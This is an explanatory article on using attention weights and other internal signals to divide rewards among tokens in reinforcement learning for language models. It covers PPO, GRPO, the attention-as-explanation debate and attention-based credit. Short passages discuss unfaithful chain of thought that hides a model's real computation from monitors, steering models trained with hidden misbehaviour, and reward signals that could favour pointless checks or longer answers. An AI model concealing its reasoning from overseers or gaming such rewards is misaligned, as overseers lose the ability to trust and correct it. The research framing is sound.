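# Attention and other internal signals in reinforcement learning for language models

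## How reinforcement learning updates a language model and what attention records

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the response a number, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Developers apply this training to models that can already write fluent text, to make them more useful or better at mathematics and programming.

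The score usually covers the whole response, and standard training applies it equally to every token (a word or word fragment that a language model handles as a unit). A thousand-token response may contain a step that solved the problem, a paragraph of pointless rechecking, and an arithmetic slip that a later line repaired, and training reinforces or discourages all three to the same degree. Deciding how much each token or step contributed to the final reward is called credit assignment. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of this problem, Zhang (2026) puts a typical response at about 500 tokens for easy maths problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Zhang calls the uniform treatment a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter responses.

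While producing a response, a language model computes many values that never appear in the text. These include attention weights, which set how much each position draws on each earlier one. A series of papers, most of them from 2025 and 2026, proposes using such internal signals in training alongside the score the response receives. Understanding what these papers change requires knowing how the ordinary update works.

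### From a score to an update

A language model generates text one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The sampling software draws one token from these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for assigning these probabilities. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training, and the reward is the rollout's score.

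Some rewards come from a reward model, a separate model that developers train on human preferences to score new responses. OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT established this practice, as Zhang recounts. A verifiable reward needs only an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests. *Reinforced Attention Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, gives a reward of 1 for an exact match with the right answer and 0 otherwise, and adds a second reward for following the required format. Such checks take little compute, but they work only for tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and they don't measure how the response reached its answer.

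A reward model can cover open-ended tasks, at the price of being an estimate that may go stale. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, warns that an old reward model may no longer suffice once the policy has changed, and tries retraining it on fresh rollouts mixed with 10% of older data. (The line between the two sources of reward is not perfectly sharp. DeepSeek's reward model learned from labels that an answer check had produced, not from human preferences.)

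The update does not use the raw reward. It uses the advantage, which is how much better or worse a rollout scored than expected. A reward of 1 means little on a prompt that the policy always answers correctly and a lot on one that it nearly always fails. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters:

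$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $N$ is the number of sampled tokens, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, $a_t$ is the next token, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage. The gradient of the log-probability gives the direction of parameter change that makes $a_t$ more probable. The advantage scales this change, and a negative advantage reverses it.

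Suppose the policy gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the sampler draws the second. For simplicity, suppose also that the update acts directly on the scores that determine the probabilities, with a small step size of 0.1. With an advantage of +1, the update raises the second token's probability from 0.30 to about 0.32 and lowers the other two. With an advantage of −1, the same step size lowers the second token's probability to about 0.28.

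Sampling rollouts is expensive, so it is tempting to take many steps on each batch. Schulman and colleagues note that this often leads to destructively large updates. Their remedy, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), divides the token's current probability by its probability at sampling time. This gives a ratio $r_t$, and training maximises

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

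where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is again the average over the sampled tokens and $\epsilon$ is, say, 0.2. In the example the ratio starts at 1. With a positive advantage, the incentive to raise the token's probability vanishes once 0.30 has become 0.36; with a negative one, the incentive to lower it vanishes at 0.24. The minimum matters when things have gone the wrong way. If updates on other tokens have pushed a well-rewarded token down to 0.20, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient still pulls the token back up. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that the initial random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Without clipping or any other penalty the average was −0.39, dragged below zero by one task. Clipping limits how hard the update can push a token. It does not separate the tokens that mattered from the rest.

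### Four rollouts for one prompt

PPO has to know what score to expect, and it normally gets the estimate from a second learned network, the critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the critic. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and measures each reward against the others:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

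Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, not a probability ratio. The credit assignment problem arises because the right-hand side does not contain $t$, the position of the token, so every token in a rollout gets the same value.

Suppose four rollouts for one prompt earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. If the second rollout consists of nine hundred tokens of sound algebra and one misread sign near the end, every token gets −1, and the update makes the algebra less probable along with the mistake.

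Such errors partly cancel over many rollouts because correct algebra appears more often in successful ones, which is presumably why the method works at all. A method that identified earlier which tokens mattered should need fewer rollouts.

If all four rollouts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the prompt (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). If only one succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the three incorrect rollouts get −0.58 each and the correct one gets +1.73, nearly twice the +1 it would get if two had succeeded. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation biases the update toward prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

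*DeepSeekMath* drew 64 rollouts per question and made a single update on each batch. The ratio is 1 for every token at that update, so clipping had no effect. The original objective also penalizes drifting from a reference copy of the model. It averages the loss within each rollout before averaging over rollouts, so a token in a 2,000-token rollout has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 200-token rollout.

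According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most training libraries now average over all the tokens of a group together. *AgentMath* (2025) drops the drift penalty and raises the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability in an update. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 beyond 0.012. With these changes, all tokens within a rollout still share one advantage.

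DeepSeek's researchers also tried dividing credit more finely, using a method they call process supervision. A second kind of reward model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. With a model of 1.3 billion parameters, this method beat using one score per rollout on two maths benchmarks. Finer credit can therefore help, but Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *ATTNPO* that existing methods of this sort need either additional sampling or a trained reward model, and still often misplace the credit. Attention weights are attractive by comparison because the model computes them anyway.

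### What attention records

Most language models today are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). A transformer keeps a vector, called the hidden state, for every position in the text and revises it layer by layer. Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between positions.

Learned matrices turn each position's hidden state into three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and the higher the score, the more of the second position's value flows into the first. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

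$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising $e$ to each score and dividing each result by the row's total. For example, the third token of a text might have scores of 2 for the first token, 1 for the second and 0 for itself. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, with a total of 11.11, so the attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values were the single numbers 6, 0 and −6, the output would be about 3.5. Because the weights add up to 1, an increase in one position's weight reduces the total weight of the others by the same amount.

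Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores from getting too large. In the original model $d_k$ was 64, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 correspond to raw dot products of 16, 8 and 0. Without the division, the first token would get more than 99.9% of the weight, and almost no gradient would pass through the softmax.

A language model has to predict each token from the text before it, so a mask sets the attention weight on every later position to zero. A head is one attention computation with its own matrices, and each layer runs several heads in parallel. An attention map is the table of all of one head's weights over one text. The original transformer had eight heads per layer and six layers in the part that generates text. Vaswani and colleagues observed that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks" and suggested that attention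 might make models easier to interpret, which other researchers have since disputed.

For a text of a thousand tokens, one attention map contains about half a million unmasked weights, and every head in every layer has its own map. Turning these weights into a training signal requires summarizing them, and the papers do so in different ways. *Reinforced Attention Learning* averages over the heads of the last layer. Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, average over the heads of the last several layers. Nie and colleagues use a test to select a few heads, after finding that most heads did no better than chance at ranking useful reasoning steps above redundant ones. If that finding holds for other models and tasks, most of the heads in an average over all heads do not separate useful steps from redundant ones. Either way, two methods described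 as using "attention" may measure rather different things.

Obtaining the attention maps also takes some work. In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) run the finished response through the model again to get them. *History-Aware Cross-Attention Reinforcement* (2025) computes its signal once per block of five tokens to reduce the overhead of capturing and moving attention weights.

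Besides attention, a model's hidden states and output probabilities can also serve as internal signals. A linear map and a softmax convert the last layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities. Han and colleagues feed the last layer's hidden states and an averaged attention map into a small scoring network. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses output probabilities to value each reasoning step by how much it raises the model's probability for the correct answer. It gives positive credit only for a gain beyond all earlier steps.

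### Where an internal signal can enter training

*DeepSeekMath* writes the updates of many training methods in a single form:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t} GC(q,o,t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right]$$

The prompts $q$ and responses $o$ come from $\mathcal{D}$. An algorithm computes the coefficient $GC$ from the reward and multiplies each token's gradient by it. An internal signal can therefore enter the update through the data, the reward, or the coefficient of an individual token. It can also enter through a loss added outside the formula, whose gradient does not come from the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

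Adding to the reward is perhaps the most obvious choice. *History-Aware Cross-Attention Reinforcement* computes a reward from the coverage and focus of the attention weights. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) trains a model that reasons about images, and grants a bonus when the tokens that depend on the image place markedly more attention on it than the other tokens do. Only rollouts with a correct answer can earn this bonus. (An added reward can also change which behaviour is best, a risk that the theory of reward shaping deals with.)

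Han and colleagues subtract the group average from their network's score, scale the result by a multiplier, and add it to the advantage, which has nearly the same effect as adding a second reward. Suppose the network scores the four rollouts from before at 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. With the multiplier of 0.3 that they used for their smaller model, the advantages change from +1, −1, −1 and +1 to +1.12, −1, −1.06 and +0.94. The two correct rollouts now have different advantages, but all the tokens within each rollout still share the same one.

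A method can give each token in a rollout its own update weight. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* amplifies the advantage of certain tokens, including those that receive a lot of attention from later tokens. Nie and colleagues rescale each step's advantage according to how much attention the step receives while the model writes its final solution. If the first of the four rollouts contained a redundant recheck, and the method gave that step a weight of 0.3, its tokens would receive an advantage of +0.3 and the rest would keep +1. These weights are never negative, so attention can change how strongly the reward affects a step but cannot reverse the effect.

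The choice of data comes before there is any reward to divide. *Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts new rollouts in the middle of existing ones, at steps with high attention scores. Rollouts that branch from the same point share everything before it, so a consistent difference in their rewards must come from what follows. This narrows down where the credit belongs.

In all of these cases the signal is normally detached, meaning that it enters the update as a fixed number and no gradient flows through it. With an added loss, gradient does flow through the signal. *Reinforced Attention Learning* treats each token's attention weights as a probability distribution over the earlier positions and measures how far this distribution has moved since the rollout was sampled. The training loss includes that distance multiplied by the advantage, so minimising it pulls attention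 back towards the rollout's pattern if the rollout was good and pushes attention away from that pattern if it was bad. The gradient flows through the attention weights to the queries and keys that produce them, so training acts on the attention pattern directly.

Researchers have different goals. Some, such as Liu and colleagues, want more improvement from the same amount of sampling and training. Others want shorter reasoning, since long responses are slow and expensive. Nie and colleagues report reasoning 60% shorter than that of their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model, although an ordinary length penalty alone had already shortened it by about half. Researchers working on images and video want better grounding, meaning answers based on what the input shows rather than on what the model would guess from the question's wording.

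Another aim is to make a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, more faithful. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for written reasoning that influences its final prediction. Running costs and task scores reflect speed, length and grounding, but they may not reveal unfaithful reasoning, because a model can answer correctly while its chain of thought misdescribes the computation behind the answer. Someone who reads that chain of thought to catch bad behaviour could therefore miss it.

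## Whether attention weights show what a model relied on

A method that gives extra credit to tokens with high attention weights assumes that those tokens influenced what the model wrote. The weights set how much each value vector contributes at a position, but a high weight doesn't prove that a token changed the answer. Researchers were already debating this in 2019, though for simpler networks and a different purpose.

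### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show what a model relied on. They used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary called the hidden state. Their networks read each text in both directions, and a single attention layer then weighted the hidden states to produce a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive. They reasoned that if attention faithfully explains why a model made its prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

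For the first test, they removed one word at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. They also computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word. They compared both measures with attention using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so the two agreed on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On a task of distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts, τ averaged only about 0.1. The gradient and removal measures agreed with each other clearly better than either did with attention.

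For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights, or searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original attention fell on "waste" and the alternative on "was", and the prediction was 0.01 both times. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

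Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but criticized the second. Its search edited the weights separately for each text, independently of the parameters that normally compute them, so no trained network had produced the alternatives. Finding a second weighting that gives the same answer also does not show that the first played no part in the prediction. A film review in this dataset averages 179 tokens and the prediction is a single number, so many different weightings will produce the same prediction.

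Their own experiments began with a check of whether attention was doing anything. On two news datasets, replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) by less than 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those datasets from the argument. They also retrained the network with eight random seeds, to see how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it. Then they trained a complete second network $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original $b$ while moving its attention away:

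$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD is the distance between the two predictions, KL measures how far the attention distributions $\alpha$ differ, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. The second network imitated the original successfully. On film reviews it reached an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, while its attention differed from the original's by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. For the same change in prediction, though, its attention could move much less from the original's than Jain and Wallace's edited weights had.

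The original weights did better in the remaining test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that sees each word in isolation, and imposed a fixed set of weights on it. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's. The learned weights evidently held information about which words matter. (On a dataset of anaemia patients the imitator's weights worked just as well.)

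Both sides agree that a network can reach the same predictions with very different attention, at least in some classification tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not reproduce this for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that some training objectives make such alternative attention patterns harder to find. The remaining disagreement was mostly about the meaning of "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a faithful explanation from a plausible one, which a reader would accept as reasonable, and argue that attention can still provide a plausible one. Akula and Zhu, in *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), dispute even its usefulness to readers. They ran human experiments on tasks where attention correlates with importance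 and concluded that it still fails as an explanation that would make people trust the model.

Credit assignment requires less of attention weights than either side of the debate demanded. The weights only have to rank influential tokens above the rest more often than chance would. A τ of 0.37 would be enough, and a τ of 0.1 would barely be enough. Whether a human finds the weights convincing makes no difference, and it hardly matters that other weights could have given the same answer.

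### Why a high weight can mislead

A head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the weights. In the three-token example of the previous section, the weights were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the values were 6, 0 and −6. The second token contributed nothing because its value was 0, even though its weight was nearly three times that of the third. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that in the language model GPT-2, positions with low weights can have much longer value vectors. By the paper's arithmetic, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

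*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring $\|\alpha f(x)\|$, the attention weight times the length of the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. According to *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), that work found that frequent words often get high weights but have short vectors. The correction takes little compute once the attention maps are available.

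Mixing between layers is harder to correct. By the last layer, the hidden state at position 40 also contains information from other positions. A large weight on position 40 may therefore reflect a number that came from position 3, and a training method would then credit the wrong token. Jain and Wallace's results suggest how much mixing matters. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, τ between attention and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews, and it rose on every other dataset too. A transformer mixes positions again in every layer. Attention rollout tries to correct for this by tracing paths through the attention maps of successive layers, but Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *AtMan*, note that it often emphasizes irrelevant tokens.

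The third problem is the attention sink, a token that receives a lot of weight but carries little content. It is usually the first token of the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this token gets 20–50% of all attention in some cases, even when it only marks the start of the text. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads.

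The softmax is part of the reason the first token receives so much weight, since a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token is a convenient place for this weight because every later position can attend to it, while the mask prevents it from attending to any of them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so the weight it receives moves little information.

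Attention sinks may be useful to the model. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that they keep information from different positions from mixing too much. If a start marker always came first in training, removing it afterwards removes the sink. A model trained without the marker forms a slightly weaker sink on whatever token comes first. The sink may also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), which deals with models that read both images and text, cites an analysis according to which the sink encodes global information that shapes the output.

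Leaving out the first token does not solve the problem for a training method, because the survey also lists strong delimiters and words with little meaning as sinks, and a long response contains many of these. Sinks can also distort the choice of heads. Li and colleagues rank heads by how far back they attend on average, weighted by attention, and call roughly the top 30% globally focused. If a head at position 600 puts half its weight on the first token, that token alone adds about 300 to the head's average distance, so the ranking may favour heads that mostly attend to the sink. Their token scores limit the effect because they count only the attention that a token receives from positions 10 to 100 places later.

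### Suppressing attention to a token

A direct way to test whether a token matters is to interfere with it and measure how the output changes. Deiseroth and colleagues first record the cross-entropy of a target output, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. They then choose one input token, multiply all the attention scores that point to it by $1-f$ before the softmax, in every head and layer, and run the model again. They set $f = 0.9$, which shrinks the scores to a tenth. They take the rise in cross-entropy as the token's influence and repeat the procedure for each token.

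With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, suppressing the first token lowers its score to 0.2 and changes the weights to about 0.25, 0.55 and 0.20. In one of their examples, the model predicted "fries" after "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with a cross-entropy of 1.72, or a probability of about 18%. Suppressing "burgers" had a larger effect than suppressing any other token, with a score of 14.2.

Multiplication leaves a score of 0 unchanged and moves a negative score up towards 0, which increases the token's weight instead of lowering it. Höth and colleagues, whose training method builds on AtMan, present AtMan in a form that adds a fixed negative number to the scores, which lowers a token's weight whatever its score was.

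Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan on questions whose answers appear in a given paragraph, and checked whether the tokens it highlighted matched the passage that annotators had marked. On a model with 6 billion parameters, AtMan had a mean average precision of 73.7. The best gradient-based method had 72.7, and two generic ones had 49.5 and 51.7. The one-point lead is small, and agreement with human labels is only indirect evidence about what the model used. AtMan's main practical advantage is that it needed less than half as much memory as the gradient-based method.

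AtMan works less well when the same information appears in several places, because suppressing one copy changes little if the model can use another. An object in an image covers many patches, so Deiseroth and colleagues suppress similar patches together. Written reasoning often repeats its intermediate results, so suppressing single tokens probably understates their importance there.

Suppressing tokens one at a time is also slow, because a 4,000-token response takes 4,000 forward passes. Suppressing whole paragraphs at once reduces the number. Höth and colleagues avoid these separate tests by learning one mask for each rollout. They also call saliency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a chain of thought can influence the answer without describing how the model reached it.

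### Receiver heads in reasoning models

The experiments described so far used short texts. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied long written reasoning, mainly in a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They took ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time and generated one correct and one incorrect response to each. The 20 responses averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

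For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention between every pair of sentences, then computed how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four positions later. Most heads spread this attention fairly evenly, but some, which they call receiver heads, concentrated it on a few sentences. They found these heads using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a few extreme values.

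Heads that scored high on half of the problems tended to score high on the other half ($r = 0.67$). The 16 strongest receiver heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. This agreement is less remarkable given that the average for randomly chosen heads was 0.45.

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether these sentences mattered by resampling. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations with it in place and 100 from the point just before it. From the second group, they kept only the continuations in which the model wrote something with a different meaning, then compared the two groups' final answers. This is close to the comparison required for credit assignment, because an update changes how likely the model is to write that sentence rather than another.

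One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was initially likely to answer 20, which is wrong because it counts a leading zero. In its thirteenth sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. An older test, which stops the model and forces it to answer immediately, did not detect that sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the calculation.

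Across the responses, sentences that received more attention from receiver heads also tended to have larger effects on later sentences, but the rank correlation was only 0.22. Noise in the resampling lowers that figure somewhat. Planning sentences and expressions of doubt scored high on both measures, and routine calculations scored lower. Self-checking sentences received a lot of attention from receiver heads but had comparatively little effect on the answer when resampled. A training method that rewards attention could therefore encourage checks that don't change anything.

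Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the token probabilities of later sentences changed. These measurements agreed with resampling about as weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. They concede that blocking attention creates a situation that did not occur in training, and that a sentence's position in the response confounds the receiver-head scores.

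Their last test removed heads on 32 problems where the intact model scored 64.1%. Removing 512 receiver heads, over a quarter of the total, reduced accuracy to 27.7%, while removing as many other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37.3%. With 256 heads removed, the figures were 48.8% and 52.7%, and with 128 removed, the model did about as well as the intact model. Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than others, but the model can do without any small group of them.

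Other researchers have already put the idea to use. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) scores the sentences of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model by the attention they receive through receiver heads. Li and colleagues compared receiver heads with their own globally focused heads on 70 questions, and found that the peaks in token importance coincided in 61% of cases, against 22% by chance. This supports the claim that the two selections pick out similar tokens. It says less about whether the tokens matter, since both selections start from attention and could share its biases. (Li and colleagues also replaced highly attended tokens to see whether the continuation changed, which is a better test.)

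A newer approach looks inside the attention score itself. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows, the score between two positions then splits into a sum over pairs of features:

$$s = \sum_i \sum_j z_i z_j\, s_{ij} + \text{bias terms}$$

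Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the attending position, $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ at the attended position, and $s_{ij}$ is a fixed number that depends on the head's parameters. If the strengths are 2 and 3 and $s_{ij}$ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. An ordinary attention map shows that one token attended to another, and this decomposition also indicates which content produced the match.

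Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues develop such a decomposition in *Feature-Resolved Attention* and use it to steer models deliberately trained to misbehave. In a 33-million-parameter model, they completely suppressed a hidden behaviour and recovered the original text word for word in 20% of cases. In another test, they intervened on the queries and keys, which determine where attention goes, and report close to 40% more control over the misbehaviour than conventional steering gave. Earlier interventions had mostly targeted the values and output matrices, which determine what information moves. These results are good evidence that attention patterns can affect behaviour, but they come from steering finished models, not from dividing rewards.

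### Extracting the maps and choosing among them

The software that trains and runs large models normally uses flash attention, which saves memory by computing attention in small blocks and discarding the weights as it goes. The full attention map never exists at once, so a method that needs it has to run slower code or recompute the map.

Li and colleagues keep a third copy of the model, besides the one that generates responses and the one that trains, to run one extra pass with ordinary attention over each finished response. They copy the new parameters to it after every update. They describe the added delay as small, which is plausible because generating the response took hundreds or thousands of sequential passes.

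Memory is the tighter limit, since the size of a map grows with the square of the text's length. At two bytes per weight, a map takes 2 megabytes at 1,024 tokens, 134 megabytes at 8,192 tokens, and 1.8 gigabytes at 30,000 tokens. Li and colleagues read only five layers. If each had 32 heads, keeping all 160 maps at once would take about 21 gigabytes at 8,192 tokens. Averaging the heads during the pass avoids most of this, but requires choosing the heads beforehand.

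*Reinforced Attention Learning* takes its attention weights from the last layer, where information from different positions has mixed the most. Li and colleagues use five layers spread across the middle third of the network. Bogdan and colleagues found that receiver heads were more common in the late layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, so sampling only the middle third would miss many of these heads. They found no such trend in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so a rule about which layers to use may not carry over from one model to another.

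Selecting heads with a test, as *ATTNPO* does, seems safer than selecting them by location, provided the test measures usefulness. Kurtosis and reading distance don't, because they describe only the shape of a head's attention. The selection also needs to be repeated if training changes what the heads do.

All these methods presuppose softmax attention, and some newer models replace it in many of their layers to save memory and time. In the simplest form of linear attention, a layer keeps a matrix $S_t$ of fixed size and updates it at every token:

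$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)\,v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top}\phi(q_t)$$

Here $\phi$ is a fixed function, $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the query, key and value, and $o_t$ is the output. The layer never computes an attention map, because $S_t$ merges all earlier tokens. One can compute a token's share afterwards as $\phi(q_t)^{\top}\phi(k_s)$, though without a normalizing step these shares need not add up to 1. Many versions also fade or overwrite old content, so a token's share also depends on everything that came after it.

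Hybrid models combine such layers with ordinary attention layers, so a method could still read attention maps from the ordinary layers. Those maps would omit whatever a token contributed through the linear layers. AtMan would have a similar problem, because a token suppressed in the attention layers could still affect the answer through $S_t$. Every transformer in the experiments above uses softmax attention, so the results give little guidance about hybrid models.

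## Dividing one reward among tokens with a reward model's attention

A reward model is usually a transformer too, so it has its own attention maps. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a method called Attention Based Credit, which gives each token of a response a share of the reward in proportion to the attention it gets from the reward model. SECRET, an earlier method for other kinds of reinforcement learning, also redistributed rewards by attention, but it required training an extra network to supply the weights. The per-token reward in Attention Based Credit is "free" because, when developers train on human preferences, the reward model already exists and computes its attention weights anyway.

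### How the method works

The reward model's parameters stay fixed during training. The model reads the prompt and the finished response, and an output layer turns the hidden state of the last token into a score. The last token attends to the tokens before it to form that hidden state. Attention Based Credit takes the last token's attention weights from the last layer, averages them over the heads, drops the weights on the prompt and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

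If a response of five tokens gets a reward of 2.0 and the rescaled weights are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the tokens receive 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Ordinary PPO training would give the first four tokens nothing and the fifth 2.0, and the critic would have to estimate how much the earlier tokens contributed.

A parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1 mixes the two schemes. For a response of $T$ tokens with reward $r$ and weights $\alpha_t$, token $t$ receives

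$$\hat r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\, r + (1-\beta)\, r\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]$$

where the last factor is 1 for the final token and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 0.5$, the five tokens receive 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.1, which again add up to 2.0.

The method needs only the final token's row of each attention map, so it avoids most of the memory use of storing full maps. But it requires the policy and the reward model to split text into the same tokens, which rules out many publicly available reward models.

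PPO converts the shares into the numbers that multiply the gradients. For each token, it adds up the rewards from that token onward, which in the example gives 2.0, 1.8, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and compares the sum with the critic's prediction. It also shrinks distant rewards by a factor $\lambda$ per token, often 0.95, and uses the critic's predictions to make up the difference. Early in training those predictions are almost uninformative, so a reward 100 tokens away reaches a token at about 0.6% of its strength. Redistribution places some of the reward closer to earlier tokens, where it shrinks less, so it could speed up learning even if it adds no information.

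### What stays the same and what does not

Extra rewards can have side effects. A policy that earns a bonus for every step towards a goal may learn to walk back and forth. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of extra reward is safe. It requires a potential $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to every state, and pays the change in potential:

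$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are successive states and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. A policy that is optimal with this potential-based shaping is also optimal without it. Walking back and forth gains no reward, because each step back subtracts what the step forward added.

Chan and colleagues apply the theorem with $\gamma = 1$ and the potential $\Phi(s) = r\sum_{t\le |s|}\alpha_t$, where $|s|$ is the number of response tokens so far. The potential rises by $\alpha_t r$ at token $t$, which is that token's share of the reward.

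However, $r$ and the weights come from the finished response, so the potential of a partial text depends on how the response ends. Suppose a response begins "The film was". If one continuation earns a reward of 2.0, with half of the attention on these three words, the partial text has a potential of 1.0. If another earns −1.0, with a fifth of the attention on them, the same text has a potential of −0.2.

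Chan and colleagues define $r$ as the reward of whatever the policy would write next, averaged over possible continuations if the policy samples. This gives each partial text a single potential, but that potential changes with the policy, and the theorem requires a fixed function of the state. Once $\Phi$ is an average, its change from one token to the next no longer equals $\alpha_t r$.

Another problem is that the potential in the proof ends at $r$ rather than zero. Without discounting, shaping rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one. This total must be the same for every response to a prompt, so the potential normally returns to zero when an episode ends. Ending at $r$ adds a second copy of the reward. That happens to be harmless, but a potential that ended at the length of the response, for example, would train the policy to write longer responses.

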